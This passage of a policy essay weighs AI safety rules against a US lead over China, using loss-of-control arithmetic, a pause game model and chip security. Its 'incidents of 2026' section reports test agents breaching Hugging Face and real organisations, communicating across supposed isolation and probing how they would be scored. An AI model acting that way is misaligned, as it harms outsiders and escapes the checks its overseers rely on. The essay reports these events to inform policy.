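The two losses also tend to occur together. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) examines the belief that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, losing control of such a system would be more damaging and more likely, because the system would have to be powerful and able to act on its own, and the race would draw resources away from research on controlling it. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a country has a decisive advantage only while it controls its own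 AI. Very fast self-improvement makes that control harder to keep.

A fast takeoff is the main way for a lead to become permanent and also the main way for people to lose control. If F is the probability of a fast takeoff, both extreme outcomes depend on it:

F × h × harm of losing control > F × c × cost of a permanent Chinese lead

In this version, h and c are the changes in probability if a fast takeoff happens. F appears on both sides and cancels out, so someone who thinks a fast takeoff has a 5 per cent chance faces the same choice between these two extremes as someone who thinks it has a 50 per cent chance. A lower F makes both extremes matter less compared with ordinary harms such as cyber attacks. It is therefore inconsistent to argue that recursive self-improvement would make a lost lead permanent and then dismiss loss of control as science fiction.

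The partial exception is Sytsma's slower and much rarer route, in which hardware and wide use make a lead overwhelming. Someone who expects that route could worry about a permanent lead without worrying about loss of control, but there would also be years to repeal a harmful rule.

### If the rival is an authoritarian state

Some hawks accept that AI could escape control but still oppose slowing down, because they see permanent Chinese dominance as a comparable catastrophe. According to the testimony published by FDD, AI will determine whether the United States and its allies or "an axis of totalitarian regimes" can lead in virtually all technologies. Vice President JD Vance has worried that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", a remark Arbel and Tokson also quote.

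The test can accommodate this view. The fourth column of the table treats the two outcomes as equally bad, and reporting duties still pass there if they lower the risk of losing control by 0.02 percentage points. The pause is a closer call because it has to lower that risk by six points. If extinction is ten times as bad as living under Chinese dominance, the pause has to lower it by 0.6 points. People who value liberty and survival differently will disagree about that ratio, and forecasts can't settle the disagreement.

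The hawks' other argument is that if Chinese developers are less careful than American ones, slowing the Americans may raise the overall risk that somebody loses control. Suppose an American company that got there first would have a 15 per cent chance of losing control, and a one-year pause would cut this to 5 per cent. Under the table's assumptions, the pause would also raise China's chance of getting there first from about 2 per cent to 66 per cent. The pause would then lower the overall risk only if the Chinese developers' chance of losing control were below about 20 per cent. If it were 30 per cent, the pause would raise the overall risk from 15 per cent to 21 per cent.

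This is a serious objection to a unilateral pause but a weak one to reporting duties, which would need to lower the American risk by only 0.03 points to make up for the same shift. The objection also assumes that Chinese developers learn nothing from American safety work. Race advocates complain that safety discoveries spread freely and rivals benefit without paying for them. That is a drawback in a commercial contest, but if the worry is a Chinese company losing control of its AI, Americans should want that company to copy their safety methods.

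There is little evidence on how carefully China would act if it were close to the lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Graylin and Rosenwasser infer the same from Beijing's decision to discourage purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, since a country determined to race would buy the better chips. But the FDD testimony quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, as saying that China imports technology to catch up and eventually take the lead. Beijing may have discouraged the purchases so that it could race for longer with its own chips.

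### When it pays to pause alone

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to ask when a country would pause out of self-interest. Two countries each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and an uncontrolled superintelligence imposes a loss of C on everyone. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

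A simplified example with invented odds shows how this works. Suppose W is 1, so the loser gets nothing, and catastrophe can happen only if the winner raced. The leader wins nine times in ten if both countries make the same choice, but only six times in ten if it pauses alone. Its expected results when its rival races are

pause alone: 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.15 × C

race as well: 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.15 × C

Pausing is better for the leader once C is above about 1.8. By the same arithmetic, the country behind will keep racing against a paused leader until C reaches 4. If C is between these values, the leader does best to pause even though it knows its rival will race, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". American hawks fear this situation, but here the leader chooses it for its own benefit. In their model, the pressure to race is greatest when the two countries are nearly level, which is a good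 reason to want a lead.

The conclusion depends on the 15 per cent figure, which Roussel and colleagues chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are closer to 5 per cent, and with that figure the leader in the example would pause only if C were above 8.5. The model also assumes that pausing removes the risk entirely, but a pause may only postpone it. Two of the researchers behind the paper are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

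### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report.

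On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters. Within days, Amodei and Altman were both calling for a slower pace.

These events make it hard to dismiss the harm that rules might prevent as imaginary. AI agents attacked outsiders without being told to, and OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents were responsible. But the companies regained control, and the damage was far short of catastrophic. The incidents are therefore better evidence about the chance of moderate harm than about the chance of losing control for good.

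The summer's incidents also complicate the case for testing rules, because both companies' models caused them during tests. A law that required more testing of dangerous skills but set no standard for isolating the models could add to the risk it was meant to reduce. The incidents make reporting rules look more useful, although a company can report only what it has noticed.

### Rules that could lengthen the lead

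Alexander argues that safety rules are now so light, and their side effects so uncertain, that they could just as well lengthen the United States' lead as shorten it. The test so far rests on the assumption that every rule shortens it.

Alexander's most convincing example is security. California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and he calls it the strictest existing AI security law. A Chinese company that stole the weights would gain the whole observed lead, about 6.5 months, at once. A reporting law that shortens the lead by five days would therefore make up for the loss if it lowered the chance of such a theft by about 2.5 percentage points. There is no evidence yet that SB 53 has done this. Companies must describe their security but may choose how good it is, and no published study compares thefts before and after the law.

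Chip tracking would affect the lead through compute. Safety advocates want chips to include technology that lets governments check their location, partly so that countries could one day verify an international pause. This would also make smuggling harder. On IFP's projections for 2026, stopping a tenth of the smuggling would lengthen the unaided lead by about ten days, twice as much as the reporting law would shorten it. No government has yet shown that such tracking works on a large scale, and Malaysia's success against smuggling came from export permits, not tracking devices.

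The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 bears on Alexander's argument that light rules now prevent harsh ones later. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that it was the first time Washington had applied export controls to an AI model, and that the administration then extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. No disaster had happened, so governments evidently do intervene abruptly without one. A federal procedure for handling suspected weaknesses in safeguards might have prevented the order, but that is a guess.

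Abiri gives a more encouraging historical example. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safeguards, with stricter ones for more dangerous work, and official American guidelines followed in 1976. Paul Berg, who helped organise the meeting, wrote 33 years later that none of the countless experiments since had harmed public health. These precautions did not prevent fast progress, but the biologists were not worried that a rival power would gain a permanent advantage while they waited.

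Finally, Alexander hopes that American caution would strengthen Chinese officials who favour safety. Chinese state media reacted with hostility to the September calls for a slowdown, which is evidence against this, though an ordinary safety law without demands for tighter chip controls might get a better reception.

### Is it a race at all?

Some critics think that weighing a lost lead against prevented harm already gives the China argument too much credit. Alvin Graylin called the claim that China won't slow down, and will therefore win, "complete BS" on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Elsewhere, he and Rosenwasser point out that Chinese developers had registered more than 700 generative models with regulators by the end of 2025. But the registration rule applies only to public services, so it doesn't slow frontier training.

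Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" because it implies a finish line. They argue that a country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation, and that politicians who want this should say so. They also say that knowledge leaks too easily for a lead to last. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. They make exceptions for stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. Leads there have lasted decades because they depend on factories and skills, which can't be downloaded.

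Hawks can reply that even a contest with no finish line may reach a point after which the leader can't be caught, and Arbel and Tokson concede that recursive self-improvement might create one. The exceptions they cite also show that leads in technology can last. But the lasting lead in chip-making belongs to the United States and its allies, and no safety rule for AI developers would end that lead.

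Abiri objects that racing makes the racer less secure. He argues that AI without rules will bring disinformation and cyber attacks in the near term, then spread knowledge of biological weapons, and eventually produce systems that nobody controls. The best answer is that American rules cover only companies that do business in America. A rule that kept a dangerous skill out of public American models would work only until a Chinese company released an open-weight model with the same skill, perhaps seven months later. Defenders can use those months to fix software or prepare vaccines. But a shorter lead makes rules against misuse less effective, so supporters of those rules also have a reason to protect the lead.

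Abiri also answers the claim that democracies must build the most powerful AI first so that it reflects their values. He says being first doesn't make a country safe, because others will obtain the model and remove its safeguards. That is a good argument for security rules, but it doesn't show that coming second would be better. Another claim is that researchers can study the most serious failures only in the most capable models. Abiri replies that researchers already have full access to models that deceive people and still can't fix them. More time might help, but so might more capable models. A release hold allows both, because a company's researchers can keep working on the model it is holding back.

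The comparison also leaves out war. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could push governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, and that a country that feared falling permanently behind might strike first. The political scientist James Fearon is less worried, because he thinks nuclear powers could find countermeasures that would defeat even a superintelligent attacker. One state's reporting law will hardly affect this risk, but a joint slowdown might lower it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged American and Chinese officials to discuss the risk of losing control of AI at their September talks, despite the rivalry.

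Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, but they object to using it as a reason to skip the cost-benefit analysis that governments do for medicines, cars and coal plants. A China hawk could agree with them and still reject a particular rule because its costs outweigh its benefits.

### Whose interests the argument serves

Abiri explains the argument's popularity partly by who profits from it. In 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state AI rules could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models. Both companies would save money if the government followed their advice. Abiri accepts that profit can't explain why policymakers who sincerely want security accept the argument. He suggests they are influenced by zero-sum bias, a tendency to assume that one side's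 gain must be the other's loss. Psychologists have documented the bias in general, but he cites no study of officials who work on AI.

The FDD testimony is a good counterexample to the financial explanation. It calls the sale of H200 chips to China a disaster and asks Congress to stop it, against the interests of Nvidia, then one of the most valuable companies in the world. The testimony concerns chip exports and doesn't discuss safety rules, but it shows that some people who fear a Chinese lead will say so even when it costs American companies money. Supporters of regulation can have financial interests too. Anthropic, for example, would benefit if tighter chip controls and action against distillation weakened its Chinese competitors.

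A financial motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. People have used the same fear of losing to China to argue for opposite policies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, and soon afterwards that it was "nanoseconds behind". According to the FDD testimony, people who say China is catching up this fast conclude that Washington might as well sell it the chips.
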